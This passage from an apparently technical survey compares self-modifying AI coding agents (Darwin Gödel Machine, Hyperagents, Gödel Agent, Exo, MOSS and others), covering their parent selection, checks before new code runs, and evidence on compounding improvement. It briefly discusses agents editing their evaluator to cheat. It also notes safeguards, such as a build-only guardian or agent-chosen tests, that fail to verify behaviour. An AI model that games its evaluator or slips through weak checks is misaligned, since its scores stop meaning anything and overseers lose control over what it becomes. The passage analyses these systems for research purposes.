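Suppose the archive has three agents. The best solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children, so its weight is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$. The next solves 40% and has no children, so its weight is about 0.27. The third solves 20% and also has no children, so its weight is about 0.05. Their chances of being selected are 24%, 65% and 11%. The second agent is more likely to be selected than the best one because it has no children, and even the weakest has some chance. Because failed children do not count in $n_i$, an agent whose edits always break the code keeps its full weight and may be selected many times.

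A separate model, OpenAI's o1, chooses what to change. It reads the parent's code, the record of a task the parent failed, the fix the parent submitted, and the benchmark's hidden tests and their results. The developers prompt o1 for one improvement that would help with any project, not just the failed task. The prompt also includes their advice, such as to avoid loops that might never end and to make every tool work in any code repository. o1 writes its proposal as a bug report on the parent's code.

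The parent then handles this report like any other, except that it edits a copy of its own code. Changing itself is therefore very similar to the benchmark's tasks, which is why Zhang, Hu and colleagues chose coding.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is only partly self-referential. The agent can get better at making changes from version to version, but a fixed model, o1, chooses the changes using a fixed prompt. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say that nothing fundamental prevents an agent from doing its own diagnosis. They used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models they had at the time.

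Each child first attempts 10 benchmark tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two then attempts another 140. The outer loop adds a child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. It discards the others, because an agent that cannot edit code can neither fix bugs nor produce children. In the SWE-bench run, about 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) could still edit code.

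After 80 rounds, the SWE-bench score had risen from 20% to 50%. The run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. A separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The 50% score comes from tasks that had also guided the search, while the Polyglot scores come from the full benchmark, most of which the search had not used.

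The final SWE-bench agent had better tools for viewing and editing files, and it could make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Two of its ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but the line later beat every earlier version. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an announcement from Sakana AI, which developed the system with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, presents these weaker ancestors as an important source of new features. SICA's rule would probably have abandoned the path that led to the final agent. The detours may not have been necessary, though, since another run might have reached the same score more directly.

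The announcement also states that an agent with better coding scores has become better at improving itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues more carefully call this a key assumption. The search is meant to build on agents whose descendants will do well, but a coding score measures only how well an agent does now. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses which version to build on by estimating how productive its descendants will be. The system outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot while using less computing time.

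### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on its benchmark tasks being similar to editing its own code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give the counterexample that an agent could become an excellent poet without getting better at programming, so a higher poetry score would not help it rewrite itself. Another difficulty is that o1 has fixed instructions to plan how to improve the agent's coding ability, which is little help if the agent's job is to review scientific papers. People would have to rewrite the instructions for every new kind of work.

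Their solution is to combine a task agent and an improver in one program, which they call a hyperagent. The improver can edit any part of the program, including its own code. Because the two parts are separate, the task agent can learn to judge papers while the improver learns to make better changes. A hyperagent does not rely on o1 to choose its changes, because the code that chooses them is now part of the editable program.

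The first hyperagent is very simple. Its task agent sends the task to the model once and returns the reply. Its improver has a command shell and a file editor, and its main instruction is to modify any part of the code in a given folder. The improver also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds remaining. Unlike the first agents in SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the first hyperagent can already replace an exact piece of text in a file, so it does not need to add that tool.

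The outer loop works much as it does in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the improver can read the whole archive when it decides what to change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried the system on coding, predicting whether conferences would accept papers, and writing reward functions that train a simulated robot to move. They also used a fourth task, grading solutions to difficult maths problems, to test whether an improver from one field would be useful in another.

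The Hyperagents paper changes the midpoint used in the lottery that selects parents. The Darwin Gödel Machine compares every score with a fixed midpoint of 0.5, which works poorly once most agents score well above it. Scores of 0.8 and 0.9 give first factors of about 0.95 and 0.98, so the better agent has almost no advantage. Hyperagents instead uses the average of the three best scores as the midpoint. If that average is 0.9, the factors become 0.27 and 0.50, and the better agent is nearly twice as likely to become a parent, provided that both have the same number of working children.

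Hyperagents made some of their changes to the improver rather than the task agent. One hyperagent wrote a program to record each version's score and check whether progress was continuing, by subtracting the average of an earlier five scores from the average of the latest five. Another addition was a memory for conclusions and plans. In a stored note on reviewing papers, a hyperagent wrote that version 55 was the most accurate but rejected too many papers, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next change should combine their strengths. A hyperagent's improver can use this memory in the next round, whereas in the Darwin Gödel Machine an agent could write itself such a memory, but the fixed diagnosis step would not consult it when choosing the next change.

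These additions do not directly raise a hyperagent's score, which measures only the task agent. A better improver helps only if its descendants do better. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their selection rule favours agents that produce strong descendants, but the formula uses only the agent's own score and the number of its children that run. A hyperagent with an excellent improver and a mediocre task agent may therefore get few chances to reproduce. To choose hyperagents to carry over to a new field, the researchers used a different measure, which credits an agent for its descendants' gains and gives later gains less weight. That measure is closer to what the search is supposed to find, but it cannot be applied to a new version that has no descendants yet.

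Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that a fully self-referential system could change every part of itself, including how it selects parents and evaluates agents. In their main experiments, hyperagents cannot change either of these processes, and the base model, the tasks and the number of rounds are also fixed. Each round has a time limit. The researchers imposed these limits for safety, to compare runs fairly and to prevent cheating. Cheating is the most serious problem for the method itself, because if agents could edit the evaluator, the archive would fill with versions with meaningless scores. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers let hyperagents rewrite the rule for selecting parents, but not the evaluator.

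## Agents that change while they are running, and cases near the line

SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents edit a copy of the agent, not the one that is running. Other systems change the running program, which is harder to engineer. The simplest method is to restart the agent after every edit. *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* (2026) explains that a restart discards whatever the program held in memory and interrupts its task, and that a faulty edit may also disable the process that should repair it.

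### Gödel Agent

Gödel Agent, from 2024, avoids restarts by editing its code in memory. Python loads a program's functions from files and stores each one under a name. Each call looks up the name and runs the function stored there. A running program can therefore store a new function under an old name, and the next call will use the new one. This technique, called monkey patching, leaves the file on disk unchanged.

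Suppose the bug fixer has a function called "edit_file" that overwrites whole files. It can read this function in memory, write a version that changes individual lines, and store that version under the same name. Its next edit uses the new version, without the agent losing its place in the task.

Yin and colleagues organise the process around a decision function $f$, which asks the language model what to do next and returns a list of actions:

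$$a_1, \ldots, a_n = f(\pi, s, r, g)$$

The policy $\pi$, its score $r$ and the goal $g$ are the same as before, and $s$ is the agent's own code as it reads it from memory. The agent starts with four basic actions:

- Inspect: read its current code.
- Interact: try the policy on the task and get a score.
- Update: replace code in the policy or in the improver, including $f$ itself.
- Continue: call the whole improvement procedure again.

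The continue action is needed because a function that has already started keeps running its old code, even if a new version is in memory. An agent built around one long loop could replace the function containing the loop without changing its own behavior. Yin and colleagues therefore made the improvement procedure call itself recursively. The current call works through its list of actions with the old code. When it reaches the continue action, Python looks up the procedure by name and finds the new version. Changes to the improver take effect at the next call and don't have to pass a test first.

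The agent decides when to measure its score. Its instructions are to do so only after a successful modification, and to restore the original state if a bug persists. If an action crashes, the system skips the remaining actions and passes the error message to the next step. The final maths score fell by 14.8 points when Yin and colleagues removed this error handling. Even with error handling, an edit that breaks the recursive procedure can leave the agent with no working improver to fix it.

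The agent can make drastic changes. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four given numbers with arithmetic to make 24. One run started with a policy that asked the language model for the answer. After six failed attempts to improve it, the agent replaced the policy with an ordinary search program that tries the possible combinations, which solved every puzzle. In other runs, the agent kept using the model but added code to check the answers. It also changed its own improver, for example by using a software library that gives more detailed error reports.

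A monkey patch disappears when the program stops, so the improvements last only if someone saves the new code.

### Tools written in the middle of a task

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gets a coding agent to extend itself using only text added to its prompts. It starts from Mini-SWE-Agent, whose only tool is a shell. The first prompt explains how to make a tool and that the tool need not be useful beyond the current task. After every command, a short message asks the agent to look back over its steps and decide whether a new tool would help. Each tool is a script that the agent saves as a file and runs from the shell.

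Some of these tools are editors similar to the one in the bug-fixing example. One replaces, inserts or deletes text and prints a warning if the text to be replaced isn't in the file. The standard shell command for replacing text reports success even when it finds no match, so a model using it may continue as if the file had changed. Other tools suit a single bug. While working on a library catalogue, the agent wrote a script to display MARC files, a format for publication records, in readable form. Xia and colleagues argue that writing all the tools at the start would work less well, because the need for a tool like this becomes clear only partway through the problem.

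With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the added text raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 70.6% to 75.4%, or 24 more problems out of 500. The average cost per problem rose from $0.56 to $0.68. Xia and colleagues also tested the parts separately on 50 of the problems. The agent solved 31 without making tools, 32 when only the first prompt mentioned them, and 38 with the reminder after every step. The reminder raised the number of tools only slightly, from 2.9 to 3.3 per problem, and Xia and colleagues think it led to tools that suited the problem better. That is plausible, but the six-problem gain could be partly luck. Weaker models may not benefit at all. GPT-5-Nano solved 22 of the 50 problems as a plain agent and only 7 when it could make tools, often because it got stuck in a loop.

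Nothing checks a script before the agent uses it, though the agent may notice a fault from the output. The agent's loop and standing instructions never change, and it discards its tools at the end of the task, although Xia and colleagues suggest saving the useful ones in future. They describe the agent as evolving its own scaffold. This is fair in that tools are part of the scaffold, but the agent differs only slightly from an ordinary coding agent that writes a throwaway script.

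### Exo

*Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a script in a working folder from a tool in the scaffold. The model has to remember that the script exists and manage it by reasoning, whereas the scaffold can build its own tools directly into what the model sees. An Exo agent can also edit the scaffold, including the code that assembles each prompt, the code that calls the model, and the rules for when to attempt another improvement.

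The editable part of Exo starts at about 1,000 lines and is stored as ordinary files in the agent's working environment, so the agent edits it with the tools it uses for everything else. About 20,000 lines of protected code underneath keep a permanent record of the agent's actions and control when new code takes over. Krentsel and colleagues separate the two parts because an agent and its improver otherwise fail together. In Gödel Agent, for example, a bad edit to the improver can end the run. In Exo, the agent has to submit its new code to a protected component called the guardian. If the guardian accepts it, the new code takes over and continues the same task with the same history and files. Otherwise the old code keeps running.

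By default, the guardian checks only that the new code builds into a runnable program, so a line editor that deletes the wrong line would pass. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that a successful build doesn't guarantee that the code works correctly or is an improvement. They suggest that a stricter guardian could first try the code in a copy of the environment.

In a test on a version of the online game RuneScape, one of Exo's goals was to raise a character's combat skills to the maximum. Exo edited itself 16 times during the task. It wrote a tool that carries out a series of attacks without consulting the model each time, then revised the tool to give up on targets it was failing to attack. It also shortened its prompts by keeping summaries of only four earlier turns. After ten minutes Exo had spent $0.31, compared with $0.12 for OpenAI's Codex and $0.16 for Pi, another coding agent,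 all using the same model. But Exo finished the task for $3.71, while Codex spent $7.26 and Pi $7.95.

These are single runs, and combat is repetitive, so a tool is more likely to save the time it took to write. On quests, which each have different steps and places, Exo's cost averaged $0.28 per quest point over three runs, compared with $0.24 for Codex and $0.21 for Pi.

Exo's changes last beyond the task. When it trained a second character from the beginning, it reused its combat tools, made no further edits and spent $1.92. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, it first learned from 50 tasks and then attempted 100 variants of them. It passed 96.9% of the variants, the same share as the same agent without permission to edit itself, at 61% lower cost. With the weaker GPT-5-mini, Exo made few edits and never reused its new tools on the variants.

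### AgentEvolver

*AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) lets an agent revise eight kinds of component during a task: tools, skills, helper agents, workflows, connections to data sources, task environments, memory and plugins. The agent decides what to revise, and the surrounding system tracks the versions. An unrelated system from 2025 has the same name.

A revision begins when the agent notices a limitation, such as a slow operation. The agent writes a new version of the component, and a separate process checks that it loads and has the required format. The system stores the new version permanently and may put it into use at once. The agent tests how the new version behaves only after that, by comparing it with the old one on test cases. It can formally keep the new version only if every case passes and the tested version is the one in use. If a case fails, the agent can revise the component,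 restore an earlier version or unload the component.

Because of this order, a component may be active before anyone knows whether it works. The agent that wrote the component also chooses the tests. The system confirms that the calls in the test report took place, but it can't determine whether they tested the component fairly, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

The tests still catch mistakes that a loading check would miss. In one project, the agent was building an astronomy website, and a data source returned the expected number of positions but for the wrong dates. The agent revised its connection to the source to reject such data. In another project, the agent gave a helper new instructions, but the running helper did not follow them. The agent rolled back that version and later kept a corrected one.

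Revised components remain in the archive, and the agent used some of them later in the same projects. Zhang, Yang and colleagues leave open whether these components would help with unrelated tasks. They also report that on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bug-fixing tasks, the agent solved 600 of 731 problems with these abilities and 578 without them. That is a net gain of 22 problems, but the totals don't show how many problems the agent solved only with the abilities and how many only without them.

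### MOSS

In *MOSS*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat services such as Slack. They call MOSS self-rewriting, but it uses a separate coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, to write the changes.

MOSS regularly scans the assistant's conversations and collects passages where the assistant performed badly. The assistant also flags conversations in which users complain. For each batch of failures, MOSS has the coding agent find the fault, plan a repair, review the plan, write the code and review the code. MOSS then runs the new version on the failed tasks in isolated containers, and the coding agent scores the results and decides whether to try again.

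If the new version succeeds, MOSS notifies the user and waits for permission. It then stops the old assistant and starts the new one with the same conversations and memory. It checks for up to 90 seconds that the new assistant is working, and restores the last good version unless three checks in a row succeed.

Cai and colleagues demonstrated one such repair on four business tasks, such as listing support tickets that had missed their deadlines. The assistant often gave incomplete answers. The coding agent traced this to how OpenClaw handled results when the assistant combined several look-ups in one command. Its repair added 177 lines, and the average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61. The failures and the final score came from the same four tasks, so the result shows that MOSS can repair known faults but does not show that the assistant improved in general. User permission was granted automatically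 in this experiment.

Cai and colleagues chose to edit code because many deployed assistants can improve only their prompts, skills or memory. They argue that no new prompt can help if the code sends a message to the wrong place, which is a good argument for faults of that kind. They also argue that a code change takes effect whether or not the model follows instructions, but this is true of only part of their own repair. That part blocks the bundled commands outright, while the other adds a hint to a tool's output that the model still has to act on.

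### Where the systems belong

MOSS is closer to offline search than its description suggests, because an outside program writes each change and trial runs take place before the change is used. The main differences from offline search are that the tasks come from users' conversations and that the process can repeat after release.

Asking who writes a change and when it takes effect is not quite enough, because a change that waits for a new version is not necessarily tested first. In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), an agent edits a copy of itself while the running version stays the same, as in SICA. But no benchmark guides the search, and Yang and colleagues run benchmarks only after it ends. During the search, the agent reads records of earlier attempts at self-improvement, makes its changes and tries them out as it sees fit. The copy then becomes the next editor, whether it is better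 or worse.

The table therefore lists the check separately from the timing.

| System | Who writes the change | What can change | Check before first use | When it takes effect | Lasts beyond the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | Fixed improver | The function that answers questions | Validation questions | On release | Yes |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | Fixed improver | Seven kinds of scaffold component | Benchmark | On release | Yes |
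| MOSS | Separate coding agent | The assistant's source code | Trial runs and user permission | After a restart | Yes |
| SICA | The agent | Its own code | Benchmark | In the next version | Yes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent, after a fixed model chooses the change | Its own code | Benchmark | In the next version | Yes |
| Hyperagents | The agent | Its own code, including the code that chooses changes | Benchmark | In the next version | Yes |
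| SelfSearch | The agent | Its own code | Only checks the agent chooses to run | In the next version | Yes |
| Gödel Agent | The agent | Its policy and its own code | None required | At the next call | Only if someone saves the code |
| Live-SWE-agent | The agent | Its tools | None | At the next command | No |
| AgentEvolver | The agent | Eight kinds of component | Loading and format; behaviour tests may come later | During the task | Yes |
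| Exo | The agent | Everything above the protected code | The code builds | During the task | Yes |

For the systems that edit between versions, "first use" means the first time the outer loop builds on a version or someone gives it real work. SelfSearch runs the benchmarks before real work, but after the new versions have edited their successors.

### Hard cases

SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine edit their own code, yet Xia and colleagues describe them as offline methods that produce a static agent. Both descriptions are correct, because the first is about who writes the change and the second is about when it takes effect. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) groups ADAS with the Darwin Gödel Machine as systems that redesign the self-evolving policy itself. That grouping is harder to defend, because Meta Agent Search, the ADAS system, redesigns only task agents, not its own improver.

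Gödel Agent changes itself as it runs, but in Yin and colleagues' main experiments it did so before the test. For each benchmark, they ran six separate self-improvement attempts of up to 30 rounds each on validation questions, then tested the optimized policy on other questions. The improver used GPT-4o, and GPT-3.5 answered the test questions in the comparison with Meta Agent Search.

Those tests therefore measured a fixed function, which is also what Meta Agent Search produces. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) uses the term "intra-test-time" for self-improvement that is part of solving the current task. Live-SWE-agent fits this description because it writes its tools for the bug it is fixing. Gödel Agent could also work this way, but it did not during these tests. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses "inter-test-time" for improvements that carry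 over to later tasks. Exo does both, because it edits itself during one task and keeps the result for the next.

*A self-improver that developers freeze and release.* The Darwin Gödel Machine's final agent is good at editing code, and its own code is in an ordinary folder. If developers release it without access to that folder, users get a fixed agent. Its origin may explain why its code looks as it does, but no longer affects whether that code will change. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* similarly counts an exported program as self-evolving only if its deployment keeps a mechanism for updating it. Conversely, an agent may be able to change but not do so. Exo behaved as a fixed agent when it trained the second character, but its developers could not have known beforehand that it would.

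*An outside optimizer that keeps running.* *EvoTest* (2025) describes an agent that attempts the same task several times. After each attempt, a separate program called the Evolver Agent reads the full record and rewrites the acting agent's configuration. The paper describes this as a system that improves itself on the fly. That is true of the two programs together, but the acting agent never edits itself. MOSS updates a released assistant in a similar way, more slowly and with more checks. People who use such a system see the agent keep changing, just as Exo's users do. However, the changes do not improve the program that makes them. A better edit tool in OpenClaw, for example, does not help Claude Code repair OpenClaw.

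*Changes to skills or memory but not code.* Many deployed agents can write text such as skills and memory but can't change their own code. A skill file that explains how to edit long files safely may have much the same effect as a better edit tool, as long as the model follows it. Prompts and skills are part of the scaffold, so an agent that rewrites them is modifying itself. If it also consults them when it writes new skills, the process is self-referential, even though no code has changed.

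Memory is harder to classify, because almost every agent stores something. Zhang, Yang and colleagues separate what a memory contains from how it works. Recording a fault is ordinary use of the memory, while changing how the agent searches its records revises the component. This distinction is useful but doesn't settle every case, because a note such as "always run the tests before submitting" is technically content but works as an instruction. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* classifies an edit by its role rather than its file format, so code that only reorders existing operations is grouped with text changes.

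In all these systems, the model's weights stay the same and only the scaffold can improve, so a model does not improve itself even when it runs both the improver and the task agent. Gödel Agent is self-referential even though GPT-4o ran its improver and GPT-3.5 ran its policy.

Yang and colleagues provide the reverse case in a variant of SelfSearch where the initial agent makes every edit. The improver and the first task agent are identical programs, but only the task agent changes from round to round, so the improver is fixed. Sharing a model could still lead both programs to overlook the same mistakes.

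### Differences of kind and of degree

A system's improver is either fixed ($I$ in the equations) or open to change ($I_t$). Systems that change their improver differ in how much of it they can change. Live-SWE-agent can use one new tool to write the next, but its loop and instructions stay the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine can change all its own code but not the model that chooses what to change. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, the agent can rewrite all its source code, but the interface that calls the model, executes commands and records the run is fixed.

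The other difference of kind is whether new code can start doing real work before anything outside the agent has tested its behaviour. In Live-SWE-agent and Exo it can, so the user's task is the first real test. MOSS does trial runs first, although they may be too few or too easy. Exo checks that new code builds, but a program can build and still do the wrong thing. If a guardian tried each revision on sample tasks, Exo would be like MOSS in this respect, even though the agent would still be editing itself in the middle of its work.

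The remaining differences are of degree. An agent may keep a change for one task or for years, and it may write the change as text or as code. The time between updates also varies, from a new release every few months to a repair after every bad conversation. If MOSS worked through its batches in minutes, its users' assistant would change almost as often as Exo, but the improver would be the same and every version would still have gone through a trial.

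## Whether self-made improvements build on one another

The bug-fixing agent might write itself a line editor and, a few rounds later, a code search tool. If each tool lets it fix a few more bugs, the gains add up. They compound only if the line editor also helped the agent build the search tool better or faster. The score rises in both cases, so a rising score alone does not show compounding.

The argument that self-modifying agents will compound has four premises:

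- The agent's changes to itself make it better at its task.
- Skill at the task is also skill at self-modification.
- Better self-modification leads to larger gains, or to useful changes more often.
- The base model does not stop the process early.

The Darwin Gödel Machine needs all four. Hyperagents don't need the link between task skill and self-modification, because they can edit their improver directly, but they still need the other three.

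### Why a short run settles little

Take an agent that scores 20 out of 100 and an improver that closes 5% of the remaining gap in every round. After $n$ rounds the score is

$$S_n = 100 - 80 \times 0.95^n$$

A second improver also starts at 5%, but unlike the first, it compounds, because its rate grows by 5% each round, to 5.25%, then 5.51%, and so on.

| Rounds | Constant rate | Growing rate | Difference |
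|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38.1 | 39.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 52.1 | 58.2 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 71.3 | 85.8 | 14.5 |

After five rounds, the difference is about one task on a 60-task benchmark, which chance could easily produce or hide. The shape of the curve is also weak evidence, because it can flatten even when improvements compound. The compounding improver's gain falls from 4.0 points in the first round to 2.0 in the twentieth because less remains to be gained. To detect compounding, researchers have to run the same system with the improver frozen or measure the improver separately from the agent it improves.

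### Whether the changes help at all

Self-written changes usually raise task scores. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports gains for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, on the tasks that prompted the changes and on a second set. The largest gain was on AppWorld, where GLM-5 rose from 44.4% to 85.0%. The second set was not fully held out, because the system rejected changes that lowered the score on either set.

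Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested the Darwin Gödel Machine's final agents on tasks they had not evolved on. The agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score and nearly as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent improved less on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% compared with the original agent's 20.0%. Results with new models also varied. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% and the original agent 19.0%, but the Polyglot agent gained only about one point with either of two Claude models.

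### The Darwin Gödel Machine with its improver frozen

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested whether self-modification mattered by running versions of the system with one part changed. In the fixed-improver version, the original agent, with its crude edit tool, makes every edit. The newest-only version keeps no archive and always builds on the latest agent that can still edit code. The best-only version always builds on the highest scorer, much as SICA does.

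| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) | New agents that could still edit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Fixed improver | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Newest-only | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Best-only | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not reported |

The fixed improver made most of its gains early and then slowed down, and the full system finished 10 or 11 points ahead. One reason may be that agents that had improved their own tools broke their successors less often in the SWE-bench runs (last column), as we would expect if improvements compound.

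But self-modification did not help in every version. The newest-only and best-only systems both edit themselves, yet the first scored far below the fixed improver and the second scored about the same. The advantage appeared only when self-modification was combined with two things people had designed, an archive and a lottery that gave weaker agents a chance.

The experiment also doesn't show how long any compounding lasted. If the agent wrote a good line editor early and never improved its editing again, it would still beat the fixed improver in every later round, even though its rate of improvement had stopped growing. The fixed improver was also a weak baseline, because a developer planning to run one for 80 rounds would give it a line editor at the start. The comparison shows that a poor improver does better if it can repair itself, but not that self-modification beats a good fixed improver.

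The runs were expensive, and the paper reports repeats only for the full system. Its three runs averaged 40.7% on Polyglot, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The fixed improver scored 28.0%, well below this, so luck in the full system's run is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### Hyperagents outside coding

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on paper review and robot reward design, with five runs of 100 rounds for each version. In the robot task, the agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, then had to write new ones for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The table gives median scores on test tasks, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper reports them.

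| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents, fixed improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
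| Hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Much of the gain on paper review, from 0.0 to 0.710, comes from output format. The initial agent scored zero because it did not give its verdicts in the required form, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement was learning to do so. The task is to predict whether a conference accepted a paper, so an agent that used the right format and guessed at random would score about 0.5. The gain from better judgement is therefore closer to 0.2 than to 0.7.

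The testing rules made this obstacle harder to overcome. The system developed one agent for both fields, and an agent that failed a quick first check in either field was not fully tested in either. So a fixed improver that could write decent robot rewards but not well-formed reviews would have received little useful feedback.

The robot results are easier to interpret because the initial agent sometimes succeeded. On that task, Hyperagents did significantly better than the version with a fixed improver. They usually found rewards that made the robot jump, whereas the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often found rewards that only made it stand tall. But Hyperagents did not differ significantly from the hand-adapted system in either field. Adapting a system by hand may work about as well as using a self-editing improver, at least at this scale.

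The ability to edit the improver brought no clear benefit in coding. Hyperagents' score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

### Measuring the improver by itself

To measure the improver separately from the task agent, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues introduced a quantity called improvement@k, or imp@k. They take an improver $M$ and a starting task agent $A$, and let $M$ produce up to $k$ new task agents from $A$ and its descendants. $M$ itself stays frozen throughout. If $A^*_k$ is the agent with the best validation score, then

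$$\text{imp@}k(M, A) = U_{\text{test}}(A^*_k) - U_{\text{test}}(A)$$

where $U_{\text{test}}$ is the score on test tasks. An improver that takes an agent from 0.10 to 0.40 within 50 attempts has an imp@50 of 0.30.

The researchers took hyperagents from the earlier runs on paper review and robot rewards and applied the measure to grading solutions to olympiad maths problems, which was new to all of them. They transferred either the whole program, only its improver, or only its task agent.

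| What they transferred | imp@50 on maths grading |
|---|---|
| Nothing (initial improver and task agent) | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Improver only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |
| Both, from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.010) |

This is the best evidence so far that an improver can get better at improving. Nearly all the benefit carried over to a new field, where the improver's knowledge of papers and robots was of little use. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the benefit to general practices such as recording scores and keeping notes on earlier attempts.

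However, the starting score was again zero because of output format. An improver that had learned to check the format in two other fields would have a large advantage in a third, even if it was no better at anything else. The wide interval for the task agent alone, from 0.0 to 0.560, fits this explanation, since it suggests that only some runs got past the format problem. Repeating the experiment with an initial agent that already used the right format would show how much of the 0.62 remains.

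The measure compares improvers at two points, before and after a long run. If improvements kept compounding, imp@k would keep rising, so improvers from rounds 25, 50, 75 and 100 would each do better than the one before. The experiment did not test this, but a longer run, in which hyperagents edited themselves for 200 rounds of maths grading, gives a hint. Those that began with transferred programs reached 0.640. Those that began from the initial agent almost caught up, reaching 0.610, and the difference was not statistically significant. The transferred hyperagents also ended only 0.010 above the score that a frozen transferred improver had reached in 50 rounds.

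If improvements kept compounding, the early lead should grow, unless both groups were approaching a ceiling. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues favour the ceiling explanation, noting that points are harder to gain at higher scores. When they started from a strong hand-made grader instead, 200 rounds raised its test score from 0.670 to 0.700 and its accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601. Improvement beyond 0.64 was therefore possible, though perhaps not by much.

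They write that these results, from experiments in which much of the system stayed fixed, "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". Such improvement remains a long-term motivation for the work.

### Whether a good coder is a good self-improver

Even among coding agents, the best coders are not always the best at improving themselves. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* finds that an agent's benchmark score does not always match its "metaproductivity", or how well its descendants perform. A high-scoring agent may have weaker descendants than a mediocre one.

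The system therefore judges an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, set out the calculation. For each agent $a$, the system adds up the passed tests $n_s^C$ and failed tests $n_f^C$ of the whole clade, and draws a random number from the distribution

$$\text{Beta}\left(\kappa(1 + n_s^C(a)),\; \kappa(1 + n_f^C(a))\right)$$

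The agent with the highest draw writes the next version. The draws centre roughly on the clade's success rate, and a larger $\kappa$ makes them vary less.

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 3 of 10 each, while agent B passes 5 and its children pass 7 and 8. A's clade has 12 passes and 18 failures, so with $\kappa = 1$ its draws average 13/32, or 0.41. B's clade has 20 passes and 10 failures, so its draws average 0.66. Choosing between these two parents, a system that always builds on the best scorer would pick A, while this method would usually pick B. For an agent without descendants, the count includes only its own tests, so the method still starts from the ordinary score.

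According to a theorem from the same work, summarised in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a system that knew every agent's true clade value could, under certain assumptions, simulate the Gödel machine. Real systems can only estimate that value from the descendants they have created and tested.

The mismatch weakens the compounding argument but does not refute it. An agent clearly needs some coding skill to improve itself, but beyond that, a higher coding score is only a rough sign that its next changes will be better.

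Liu and colleagues then tested how much it matters what information an agent has when it edits itself. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, each edit draws on the record of one failed task. Their own system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, can also show the agent its records on two different tasks, or the record of an agent from another lineage that tried the same task. Both systems used the same small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the same starting agents. Each had 200 task tests and 24 new versions.

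| Test | Initial agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot (60 tasks) | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after evolving on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after evolving on Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

Removing the comparison between tasks lowered the Polyglot score from 93.2% to 79.7%, and removing the comparison between agents lowered it to 74.6%. Liu and colleagues ran few repeats, so the exact figures may change, but the Polyglot differences are large. The improvement came from a rule that people wrote and the agents could not edit. The quality of a self-made change may therefore depend heavily on parts of the system that do not improve themselves. Liu and colleagues also warn that a model that is better at coding but weaker at general reasoning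 may be worse at improving itself.

### Writing an update and making use of it

A change to a scaffold helps only if the improver writes something useful and the task agent uses it. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested these two abilities separately by pairing different models as improver and task agent. The improver could edit skills, and on one benchmark also prompts and memories. Everything else stayed the same.

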